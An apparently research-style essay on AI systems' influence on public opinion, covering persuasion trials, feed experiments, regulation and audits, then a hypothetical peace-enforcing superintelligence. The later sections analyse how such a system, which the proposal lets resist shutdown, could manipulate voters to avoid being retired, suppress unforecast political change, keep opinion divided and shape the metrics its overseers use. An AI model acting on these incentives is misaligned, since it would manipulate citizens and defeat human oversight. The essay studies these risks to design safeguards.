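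Professions such as teaching and medicine already have such standards, which could supply a list of safe preference shifts to exempt from a penalty. A news feed's role is harder to define. A newspaper editor, a librarian and a shopkeeper would each choose different headlines for the same reader, and each could defend the choice. Negotiated standards also depend on what the negotiators want, which widely used AI systems may influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit the damage by having many AI systems follow different standards, so that no single standard governed everything.

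### What people say about AI influence

The same answers that showed disagreement about truth also provide some evidence on whether people want AI to influence them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 265 of the 1,500 respondents (18%) opposed AI that tries to influence its users or is biased. Only 12 (1%) wanted AI to influence people, and five had mixed views. This trait drew the most opposition, followed by human-like behavior, which 5% opposed.

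The question did not mention influence, so the 18% who raised it did so unprompted, in answers that averaged 40 words. Most of the others did not mention it, so their answers don't show whether they would accept it or object to it. A direct question would probably have produced a higher figure. But the category includes complaints about bias, and some of these people may have been objecting to a political slant rather than to persuasion. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

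Many objectors wanted AI to leave decisions to the user. But some respondents asked for things that are hard to provide without influencing people, such as encouraging distressed users to seek help or encouraging people to care about others. Respondents also often distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it may do on request. A designer could follow that distinction by penalizing shifts unless the user has asked for them, a simple form of prior consent.

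### Existing rules

Laws and company policies mostly avoid deciding what people should want. They forbid certain techniques, in some cases only if harm follows.

The main legal example is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. In 2022, Franklin and colleagues quoted an early draft that covered only subliminal techniques used to distort someone's behavior and cause physical or psychological harm. The final version also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it applies if distorting behavior is either the objective or the effect. But the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever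 is higher.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibition in the same month, which address two of the problems that researchers on preference shifts have raised. They extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting training on human feedback. They also describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and conclude that it falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. A shift penalty without a list of exceptions would count heavily against this chatbot. Ammann's test would too, because the chatbot's users cannot direct a process they are unaware of.

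The shop's false countdown probably also falls outside Article 5(1)(a), because paying too much for a coat is seldom a significant harm. European consumer law separately prohibits such false deadlines. The news feed is harder to classify, because a regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique in a long series of ordinary headlines and then show that a change in someone's reading habits had significantly harmed her.

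Developers' own rules generally restrict how models may influence people, whether or not harm results. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's capacity to reason. It allows them to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. As a test for covert influence, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, told them not to steer users toward an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

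These rules suit a chatbot better than a feed, because a chatbot's techniques are visible in what it writes, while a feed influences people mostly by selecting other people's work. They also govern conduct, so a company can check them by reading conversations, without forecasting anyone's preferences. But they don't limit the total effect. A chatbot could change the minds of millions of voters without breaking any of the rules, if it used accurate arguments the voters had asked to hear.

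## Estimating an AI system's effect on public opinion

Limiting an AI system's total effect on public opinion would first require estimating the difference between public opinion with the system and without it. A shift penalty for a whole population would require the same estimate. A randomized trial can provide it without forecasting how any one person will change. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group the system, and compare the groups' average opinions.

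### Conversations with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across 19 models and 707 issues, they moved people on average 9.4 points further toward the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation. These are points on the rating scale, so the result doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

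Larger models persuaded people more, but training mattered at least as much. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, then had chatbots send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. The preference model in a shift penalty also predicts such changes, but the researchers used their predictor to increase them. In principle, a developer could instead send the reply with the smallest predicted effect.

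Opinions about famous candidates seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though a share of votes isn't directly comparable with points on a rating scale.

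Much of the effect fades within a month. About a third of it remained in the candidate experiment and 36% to 42% in the British trial. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared chatbots with human persuaders, including championship debaters. The chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

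These effects don't appear to fade at a constant rate. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months, but about 14% of the chatbots' effect remained. The comparison is rough because it combines studies with different models and participants, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. A trial that ends after a few weeks can't separate the two parts.

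The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people have such conversations. A lasting effect of 1.9 points per person would move the national average by about 0.1 points if 5% of adults had one, and by about one point if half did. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness does, so it can matter more for mass persuasion. The researchers paid their participants to chat, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a voter at home can end the chat at any time. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the candidate experiment also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for other purposes might not expect persuasion and might be less guarded.

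The 2026 experiments also tested limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's replies, which doesn't require estimating opinion. The chatbots normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held a chatbot to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. A regulator could easily check compliance with such a limit, but the limit would also slow down a tutor or a programming assistant.

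Ratings may not predict what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers therefore had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to take political actions, such as signing a real petition or donating to the organization behind it. The 2026 debating study cites evidence that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated. It also tested behavior by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

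### Changing what a feed shows

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes. This result does not establish that the algorithms had no political influence.

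*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also made them 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no detectable effect on these views.

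The difference may come from the accounts that people chose to follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users then followed those accounts. After the trial, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users keep the accounts they found through the algorithm even after it is turned off.

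A shift penalty can use a baseline that starts now or one that starts before the system had any influence. A trial that switches an algorithmic feed off measures what would happen if the algorithm stopped today, while a trial that switches it on comes closer to measuring the algorithm's full effect. A regulator who relied on the first kind of trial would have found almost no shift to penalize in the case of X's algorithm.

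The evidence for this asymmetry is not conclusive. The switch-on result comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The switch-off result is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction. For Republican priorities, the published estimate and P value imply a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

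Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much people saw of one kind of content instead of changing the whole algorithm. A browser extension re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. It used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

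The researchers equate the 2.1 degrees with about three years of change in American partisan hostility. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or from about three months to almost six years of change.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no effect on hostility between the parties. This is consistent with the re-ranking experiment, which estimated the effect of a large, deliberate change in one type of post rather than the effect of the algorithm X happened to run in the summer of 2023. Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the X trial, views on current issues moved but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than a trial lasting several weeks.

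Platforms differ in their owners, users and content, and their operators can change the algorithms during a study without telling anyone. An estimate therefore applies to one system during one period. A regulator who used it to set a penalty would have to repeat the study whenever the system changed.

### How many people a trial needs

Close elections can turn on shifts too small for most of these trials to detect. Suppose support for a party is near 50% and a regulator wants to know whether a system has changed it by half a percentage point. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size (80% *power*) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

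n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the level of support, d is the shift, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% level and 80% power. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.005, n is about 157,000. Because the formula divides by d², halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed.

| Shift to detect | People in each group | People in each group if their earlier answers explain half the variation |
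|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 628,000 | 314,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 78,500 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |

The switch-on comparison in the X trial had about 600 people in each group. By this formula, it could reliably detect only changes of about 8 percentage points or more in a yes-or-no opinion. Researchers can detect smaller changes by asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them, as the last column shows, or by using rating scales, which record finer differences than yes-or-no questions.

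Real trials also lose precision when people ignore their instructions. About 85% of participants in the X trial said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. If 85% of the group assigned to a system used it, and nobody in the other group did, a half-point effect would appear as 0.425 points, and each group would need about 217,000 people to detect it.

A larger sample doesn't correct for bias caused by people dropping out. Suppose a fifth of each group leaves, and support for the party is 2.5 points higher among those who leave one group than among those who leave the other. Even if the system had no effect, support among the people who remained would differ between the groups by about 0.6 points (0.2 × 2.5 / 0.8), which is more than the shift the regulator was looking for. In the X trial, people who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7%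 against 20.9%), although further checks suggested that this had not produced the results.

A trial with two groups of 157,000 people is far beyond what most academics can afford. Gauthier and colleagues' survey company contacted 13,265 people to end up with fewer than 5,000. For a platform with 300 million users, the 314,000 people in the trial would be about 0.1% of the audience. The platform would still have to ask them about their politics, and if one user in 20 answered, it would have to randomize about 6.3 million users to get 314,000 responses.

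### What the comparison leaves out

Even in a trial of that size, people in the control group would still have contact with people who use the system. If users pass their new opinions on to friends in the control group, the two groups become more alike, and the trial underestimates the effect.

A model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, shows how large this error could be. It represents each person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. If someone clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is

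αx₀ + βm + (1 − α − β)u,

where x₀ is the opinion she started with, m is the average opinion of the people who influence her, and u is the position of the recommended item. α and β set the weight of the first two. If she doesn't click, the last term disappears and her next opinion is (αx₀ + βm) / (α + β). Her friends still influence her, and they may have clicked.

Suppose everyone starts at 0, the feed recommends only items at 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.3 (all invented numbers). If everyone clicks every time, opinions settle at about 0.43. Suppose a trial then withholds the feed from a few people whose friends all keep using it. They settle at 0.3 × 0.43 / 0.7, or about 0.18, so the estimated effect is 0.43 − 0.18 = 0.25. Without the feed, everyone would have stayed at 0, so the true effect is 0.43, and the trial underestimates it by more than 40%.

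In this example, the trial's estimate is always α / (α + β) of the true effect. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that people give at least as much weight to their original opinions as to their friends' (α ≥ β), so this fraction is at least half. It would be less than half if friends' opinions carried more weight than people's original ones. They tested the model only in simulations, so their work explains how the error arises but doesn't measure how large it is in practice.

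Users who notice that their opinions have drifted can partly protect themselves by clicking less. This can eventually remove the feed's direct influence, but not the influence that reaches them through friends. Researchers therefore can't treat a person who has given up a feed as someone it never affected.

Researchers can reduce this problem by randomizing whole towns, so that most friends are in the same group. This requires many more people, because residents of one town tend to have similar opinions. If researchers survey 1,000 people in each town, and differences between towns account for just 1% of the variation in opinion, the required sample grows by a factor of about 11 (1 + 999 × 0.01). Detecting a half-point shift would then take 1.7 million people in about 1,700 towns for each group. Online friendships would still connect people in different groups.

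Parties and the press also respond to changes in opinion, and their responses reach both groups. If a feed makes its users more worried about immigration and a party adopts a stricter policy to win their votes, voters who have never seen the feed hear about the new policy too. Comparing the two groups misses any effect the policy has on both alike.

Such responses can also weaken the original effect. A rival party could deploy its own chatbot, and their effects might largely cancel out. In that case, as the 2026 debating study points out, the companies that build the models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Politicians could also accuse a chatbot of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics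 when they perceived it as politically biased. A trial run before such an accusation would overestimate the chatbot's later effect.

Little is known about how these effects accumulate over years. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, ten conversations would move a person 19 points. But later conversations might add almost nothing if they repeated the same arguments. A feed's influence could also build up through the accounts its algorithm leads someone to follow, since each one affects what she sees from then on. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that people are always pulled back toward their original opinions, so their model cannot show unlimited drift.

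A company could learn more about long-term effects by launching a system in different regions at different times and comparing the regions for several years. With only a few regions, though, one local scandal could outweigh the system's effect, and an enforcer that started everywhere at once would leave no region without it for comparison. Long studies also require repeated surveys, and Kanwal and Tran point out that questions can influence preferences. People who answer political questions every few months may therefore gradually become unlike the voters they are supposed to represent.

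### Audits against a baseline feed

An auditor can examine what a platform shows its users instead of measuring their opinions. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose comparing a platform's feed with a *baseline feed*, the content a user would see without algorithmic filtering. On X, this could be the chronological feed of the accounts the user follows. They prefer a baseline feed to a legal list of acceptable content because American free-speech law would probably rule out such a list, and because the standard would be based on the user's own choices.

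The platform passes if the two feeds are close enough. Cen and colleagues measure closeness by *decision robustness*, which counts feeds as close if they would lead a user to similar decisions. Comparing the feeds post by post would be too crude, since they can contain different articles that report the same facts. They find that, under certain conditions, a platform can meet this requirement and remain profitable, and that the requirement gives it no incentive to create echo chambers.

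*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) treats an audit as a statistical test of whether a platform complies with a rule. The auditor chooses an acceptable risk of error, δ. With δ = 0.05, the test should reach the right conclusion at least 95% of the time, whether or not the platform complies. A second kind of audit compares the feeds that two users receive. For example, an auditor could create two hypothetical users identical except for their age and test whether the algorithm would lead them to different beliefs. Cen and Shah had earlier developed a procedure for rules that involve this kind of comparison in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020).

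These audits need only *black-box access*, which means the auditor can submit inputs to the algorithm and see the feeds it produces. The platform doesn't have to reveal its users' personal data or its code, which it may protect as a trade secret. Some private information could still leak, because users write many of the posts in the feeds. Cen and Shah warn that a company could make the rule ineffective by choosing misleading features to describe its content. For instance, if the features recorded only a post's topic, a calm report on immigration and an inflammatory one would count as the same. An outside auditor therefore needs control over the features and the test users as well as access to the algorithm.

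A platform could pass this audit and still have a large effect on opinion. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, her baseline feed contains conspiracy theories, and the audit allows the platform to keep showing them to her. A harder problem arose in the X trial, where the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which changed their chronological feeds. An auditor who used those feeds as the baseline would treat part of the algorithm's influence as the user's own choice. Saving a list of the accounts each user followed before first using the algorithm would help, but the list would soon be out of date. A chatbot has no baseline feed, so an auditor would have to compare its answers with something else, such as the answers of an earlier model.

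An auditor needs more than black-box access to estimate an effect on opinion. Outsiders can run trials without a platform's help, but with difficulty. Piccardi and colleagues could not draw on all the posts on X, so they took the hostile posts they added to participants' feeds from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used. With the platform's cooperation, an auditor could randomly assign hundreds of thousands of users to different feeds, record what each of them saw, and be told whenever the algorithm changed. The auditor would also have to run the opinion survey independently, since a company facing a penalty benefits from finding no effect.

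## Applying the idea to an AI that enforces rules for everyone

An auditor can usually estimate a platform's effect on opinion by comparing its users with people who don't use it, and a government can punish the platform if the results are bad. An AI enforcer would have authority over everyone and might be stronger than any government, so a shift penalty for it would have to work without an unaffected group for comparison, and perhaps without anyone able to impose it.

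### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 blog post, proposes that a leading country or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than people, and limit it to keeping world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a minimal government protects people from violence and theft. The post assumes that developers can already make such a system follow its instructions. The system could be the centerpiece of a treaty that ends a race between the United States and China to build an ASI first.

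The system would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the system would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also watch the world closely enough to notice a bioweapon, and block or audit the training of rival ASIs. Its less obvious duties would include preventing extortion in negotiations between countries and stopping anyone from claiming large parts of space too early. Several readers objected in the comments that "keeping the peace" is ambiguous and that major powers would not accept so many restrictions.

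The night watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. Under that procedure, the major powers could amend its duties or retire it, probably only by consensus. In one variant, the United States and China could each build a system to oversee the other's side. In another, several systems could share the work and check one another. If countries refused to give the night watchman enough force to stop an invasion, it could rely on diplomacy instead.

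The author does not discuss shift penalties, and the researchers who developed them were mostly thinking of recommenders and chatbots. Published work covers some of the relevant problems, including how small biases spread through a social network, how a dominant persuader might behave, and why people would struggle to oversee a far more capable authority. The arguments about an enforcer's baseline, its incentive to suppress political change, and most of the possible remedies are inferences from how the methods work.

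### Why favorable opinion would help an enforcer

Suppose training rewards an enforcer for keeping the peace over many years. If the major powers retire it and a war follows, its score falls. Their leaders decide whether to retire it, and in a democracy those leaders depend on voters. The enforcer's actions can therefore affect its score by changing public opinion. According to the diagram test of Everitt and colleagues, such a causal path makes a control incentive possible.

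A consensus rule would make this kind of influence easier. If five powers had to agree to retire the enforcer, it could stay in place by keeping just one of them opposed. Shifting public opinion by a few points in one closely divided country might be enough to keep it in place everywhere.

Public opinion also affects how hard the rules are to enforce. People who resent a neighboring country are more likely to support a war against it, so an enforcer would face fewer crises if it made politics calmer or voters less interested in politics.

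Even if the proposal assumes an aligned system, manipulation is still possible. A system that follows its instructions faithfully still has to interpret them, and an instruction to keep the peace doesn't specify how much persuasion is acceptable. One commenter also doubts that a night watchman could be politically neutral. Researchers have found in experiments that training a model in one narrow kind of behavior can change its values more broadly, so a system trained for peacekeeping would probably acquire other values too.

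The diplomatic variant would have to influence governments to do its job. A system that talks a government out of an invasion has changed what its leaders believe or want, and a penalty on every shift would forbid that. Even the armed variant would rely partly on warnings, which work only if leaders believe them. Designers could exempt truthful statements to governments, but diplomats often influence a government by persuading its voters, so it would be hard to exempt diplomacy without also exempting political campaigning.

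### No world without the enforcer

Even if the enforcer were introduced one region at a time, the rest of the world would not be a clean comparison group. Countries outside the first region would know the enforcer was coming, and they might already be arming less because their neighbors were. Designers would have to forecast how world politics would have developed without the enforcer.

That forecast would have to include the wars that the enforcer prevents. Suppose that without the enforcer there would be a 20% chance of a major war within ten years, and that support for higher military spending would be 80% after a war and 40% without one. The average forecast is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48%. The enforcer prevents the war, and support stays at 40%. A penalty measured from the average would count this as an eight-point shift, even though the enforcer only prevented a war. The enforcer could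 then reduce its penalty by persuading the public to support higher military spending, until support reached 48%.

Comparing each action with inaction would not give a neutral baseline either, because an enforcer's inaction is also a political act. If a strong country threatens a weak one and the enforcer stands aside, the strong country will probably win, and everyone will know that the enforcer could have prevented it. The post's author accepts that a night watchman might have to ignore a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because China might not otherwise agree to the system. Inaction would favor China under that exemption, while an enforcer without the exemption would favor Taiwan just by being present. Taiwanese voters would think differently about independence in the two cases, even if the enforcer never acted.

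The major powers could agree by treaty to use the opinions that polls found in the year before launch as the baseline. This baseline would at least be clear, but it would make one year's politics the standard for every later generation. The author has a similar worry about the amendment procedure, and suggests that it should not name the United States and China, since they may not be important in 100 years.

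### Small shifts among many voters

Kanwal and Tran's proposed influence budget limits how far a system may shift each person's preferences. Suppose an enforcer may change each voter's chance of supporting a party by at most half a percentage point. No voter would notice so small a change, but among 100 million voters it amounts to 500,000 votes. If those votes come from the only rival party, the margin between the two changes by a million.

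To keep the total below 10,000 votes, designers would have to lower the limit to 0.01 points per person. Even if an untreated group existed, a trial would need about 392 million people in each group to detect a shift that small, based on the sample-size formula. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that when many people share an environment, the effects on them "cannot be reduced to individual optimization".

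People also pass an AI's influence on to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied AI systems that edit or explain the posts people write to one another. They asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. All nine introduced biases. When Gemma 3 improved posts on six topics, it made them more favorable to the subject on every topic except atheism.

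To estimate the long-run effect, the researchers used a model in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they see others express. The weight on the original opinion is λ. The AI replaces each expressed opinion x with mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and m is how much of the person's own view survives. If everyone is equally stubborn and the total influence each person gives and receives is the same, the final shift in average opinion equals the average bias of a single round of edits multiplied by

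(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the average is 0.45, ν is 0.55 and m is 0.95. One round of edits moves the average expressed opinion by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a point out of 100. If λ is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.24, or about 3.3, so public opinion eventually moves by about 1.7 points. In simulations on a real Twitter network, where 60% of users had an AI edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

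These multipliers depend on how readily people adopt their friends' views, which the researchers had to assume. Still, the multipliers show that a limit on an enforcer's direct effect on each person could miss most of its total effect. A limit on each person's final opinion would include what they picked up from friends, but it would again require a baseline.

A dominant persuader may even gain by keeping a population closely divided, because small shifts in opinion then decide the outcome. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs a majority for whatever policy it favors, can pay to change public opinion, and is unsure which policy it will favor next. The elite does best by either leaving opinion alone or moving it toward an even split.

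For example, suppose that moving support by x points costs x², that 60% of the public supports a policy, and that there is a 50% chance that the elite will need to overturn this majority in the next period. Suppose also that getting its way is worth more than 100 to the elite. If it waits, its expected cost is 0.5 × 10² = 50. If it first reduces support to 56.7%, the cost is about 11 now plus an expected 22 later, or 33 in total. An enforcer that needed public support for different interventions in different crises might benefit from a similar strategy, and a shift of 3.3 points could easily fit within a personal budget. However, an armed night watchman might not need majority support for anything it did.

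### Political change that nobody forecast

A system penalized when preferences depart from a forecast can gain by undoing changes it did not cause, a problem called offsetting. An enforcer would have more powerful ways to do this than a news feed. Suppose forecasters expect 30% of a region's voters to support independence, but a corruption scandal raises support to 55%. The enforcer would improve its score by bringing support back to 30%, perhaps by persuading voters or by classifying more of the movement's meetings as security threats.

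Many important political changes have surprised forecasters. In 1985, few people expected the Soviet Union to be gone by 1992. An AI enforcer penalized for departures from a typical 1985 forecast would have had a reason to hold the Soviet Union together.

The usual remedy is to update the forecast after outside events, but few events would be clearly outside an enforcer's influence. A factory might close because peace had reduced orders for weapons, and its workers might then join a new party. If designers treated the closure as an outside event, they would excuse some of the enforcer's influence on politics, but attributing it to the enforcer would give the enforcer a reason to suppress the new party. Designers would face the same choice if people started a movement to retire the enforcer because they disliked something it had done.

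Designers might ask a court or a panel to approve political changes that the forecast had missed. But its members would also live under the enforcer, and their approval is weak evidence if the system has influenced them. The post's author suggests that a night watchman might resolve ambiguities in its rules by simulating a panel of people and following whatever they would agree to. If it simulated the panel members as they are now, any influence it had already had on them would affect the result. If it simulated them as they were at launch, the founding generation's views would settle these ambiguities indefinitely.

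### Oversight by people who know much less

The enforcer might be the only party able to forecast its own political effects. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume a rough similarity in understanding between those who govern and those they govern, and considers what happens when this kind of imbalance replaces it.

Rost's test case, which resembles the night watchman, is a superintelligent system with a narrow constitutional mandate. Human institutions can override the system and must periodically reauthorize it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and assesses it on six dimensions drawn from political theory and AI safety.

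| Dimension | Question | Rost's assessment of a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | It fails if people cannot follow its reasoning, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand explanations and impose sanctions? | The answer depends partly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this |
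| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power, even if it never abuses that power? | It fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Its mandate tends to grow, but better design might prevent this |
| Resilience | Can other institutions cope if it fails? | It is a single point of failure, but better design might help |

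Central banks show how oversight works when the gap in expertise between overseers and those they oversee is smaller. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and replace its leaders. If the officials explain themselves badly, the other two checks still work. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system is doing, so the checks would weaken together. A shift penalty has the same weakness, because people need that ability to choose the baseline, check the forecast and judge whether an exception is reasonable.

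Rost adds that the system could anticipate and shape the statistics by which people judge it. It might also be the only party able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about. For instance, pollsters might ask people every month whether they trust their government, while the enforcer changed what people expected a government to do.

One objection is that Rost's conclusion is circular. The dimensions come largely from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and contest power, so a ruler beyond their understanding is bound to fail. Rost replies that the same dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while an algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. A powerful expert body therefore doesn't automatically fail. But none of these institutions is vastly more capable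 than its overseers, so the reply doesn't show that a superintelligence could pass.

Rost's second reply, which is more convincing, is to state the framework's democratic commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the proposed system or with the theory. Rost also answers the objection that the verdict is obvious by arguing that it is still useful to know which problems better design could solve.

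Someone who rejects the framework could judge an enforcer only by its results. Rost takes this option seriously but notes that people would still need an independent way to assess those results, and suggests limiting such systems to tasks where they have one. Peacekeeping partly meets this condition, since anyone can see whether a war has started. But people can't independently assess the enforcer's effect on public opinion, because nobody can see what people would have thought without it.

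### Removing the incentive

A more promising design would replace the penalty on outcomes with a path-specific objective. It would score the enforcer's peacekeeping as if public opinion had followed a default forecast, whatever the enforcer did. The enforcer would gain nothing by persuading voters to keep it or by pushing opinion back toward the forecast after an unexpected shift. Farquhar and colleagues compare this kind of restriction to asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

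One danger is that the enforcer would prefer force. Suppose it can prevent a war with 90% probability by destroying missiles, or with 95% probability by mediating between two hostile populations. If it does neither, the chance of peace is 40%. If its score ignores changes in public opinion, mediation scores only 40%, so the enforcer destroys the missiles. Designers could reward it for changing the beliefs of generals and ministers but not those of voters. However, ministers also vote, and they respond to voters. In the diplomatic variant, nearly every success depends on changing someone's mind, so an objective that ignored all such changes would reward almost nothing.

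### Political belief under one dominant actor

Removing the incentive is enough only if political beliefs are stable enough that side effects rarely harm them. Farquhar and colleagues thought these beliefs might be that stable, partly because many different influences act on people. An actor with more influence than all the others would undermine this reasoning.

Suppose 100 equally strong sources each push a person's opinion one unit to the left or right at random. The average push is typically about 0.1 units, because most of the pushes cancel out. If one source has half of the total influence, the average push is typically about 0.5 units. That source also pushes everyone in the same direction, so its effect doesn't average out across the population. Tsirtsis and colleagues similarly describe the AI in their model as an "invisible neighbor" whose fixed opinion influences every person in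 the network.

A rival would change the situation, but not necessarily for the better. When Kunievsky adds a second elite with opposite aims, each elite has a reason to move opinion to a position that the other would find hard to reverse. This can make society either more or less divided. The basic night watchman would have no equal rival, because one of its duties is to prevent anyone from building a comparable ASI that isn't aligned with it.

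On the other hand, an actor can have overwhelming force without dominating public debate. If the enforcer rarely addressed the public, people would still argue with their families, join parties and read newspapers with differing views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of a single conversation with a chatbot mostly fade, so an enforcer that almost never spoke to citizens might have little direct influence on their opinions.

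The enforcer's presence could still change politics. People who knew it was watching for dangerous plots might avoid radical groups, including peaceful ones. One commenter on the night-watchman post observes that the possibility of war as a last resort shapes relations between countries today, so whatever replaced it would matter a great deal. A minority that could no longer threaten rebellion might get worse terms from its government, then lower its expectations. These changes could occur even if the enforcer had no incentive to influence anyone, so political beliefs might not remain stable.

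### Limits on channels of communication

Designers could also restrict how the enforcer communicates. For example, they could limit its messages to governments to short reports in a fixed format, stating what it had observed, which rule applied and what it would do. They could forbid private conversations with citizens, advertising and political donations. Inspectors could check whether the enforcer followed these rules without forecasting anyone's opinions. One commenter suggests using AI investigators whose memories their operators can erase, so that only a report on the permitted subject remains. This would make it harder to use surveillance data to tailor political messages.

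Truthful reports can still affect an election through their timing. Suppose an enforcer has stopped three plots by a neighboring country and announces all of them in the week before a vote. A fixed publication schedule would reduce this problem, but urgent warnings could not wait for the next date.

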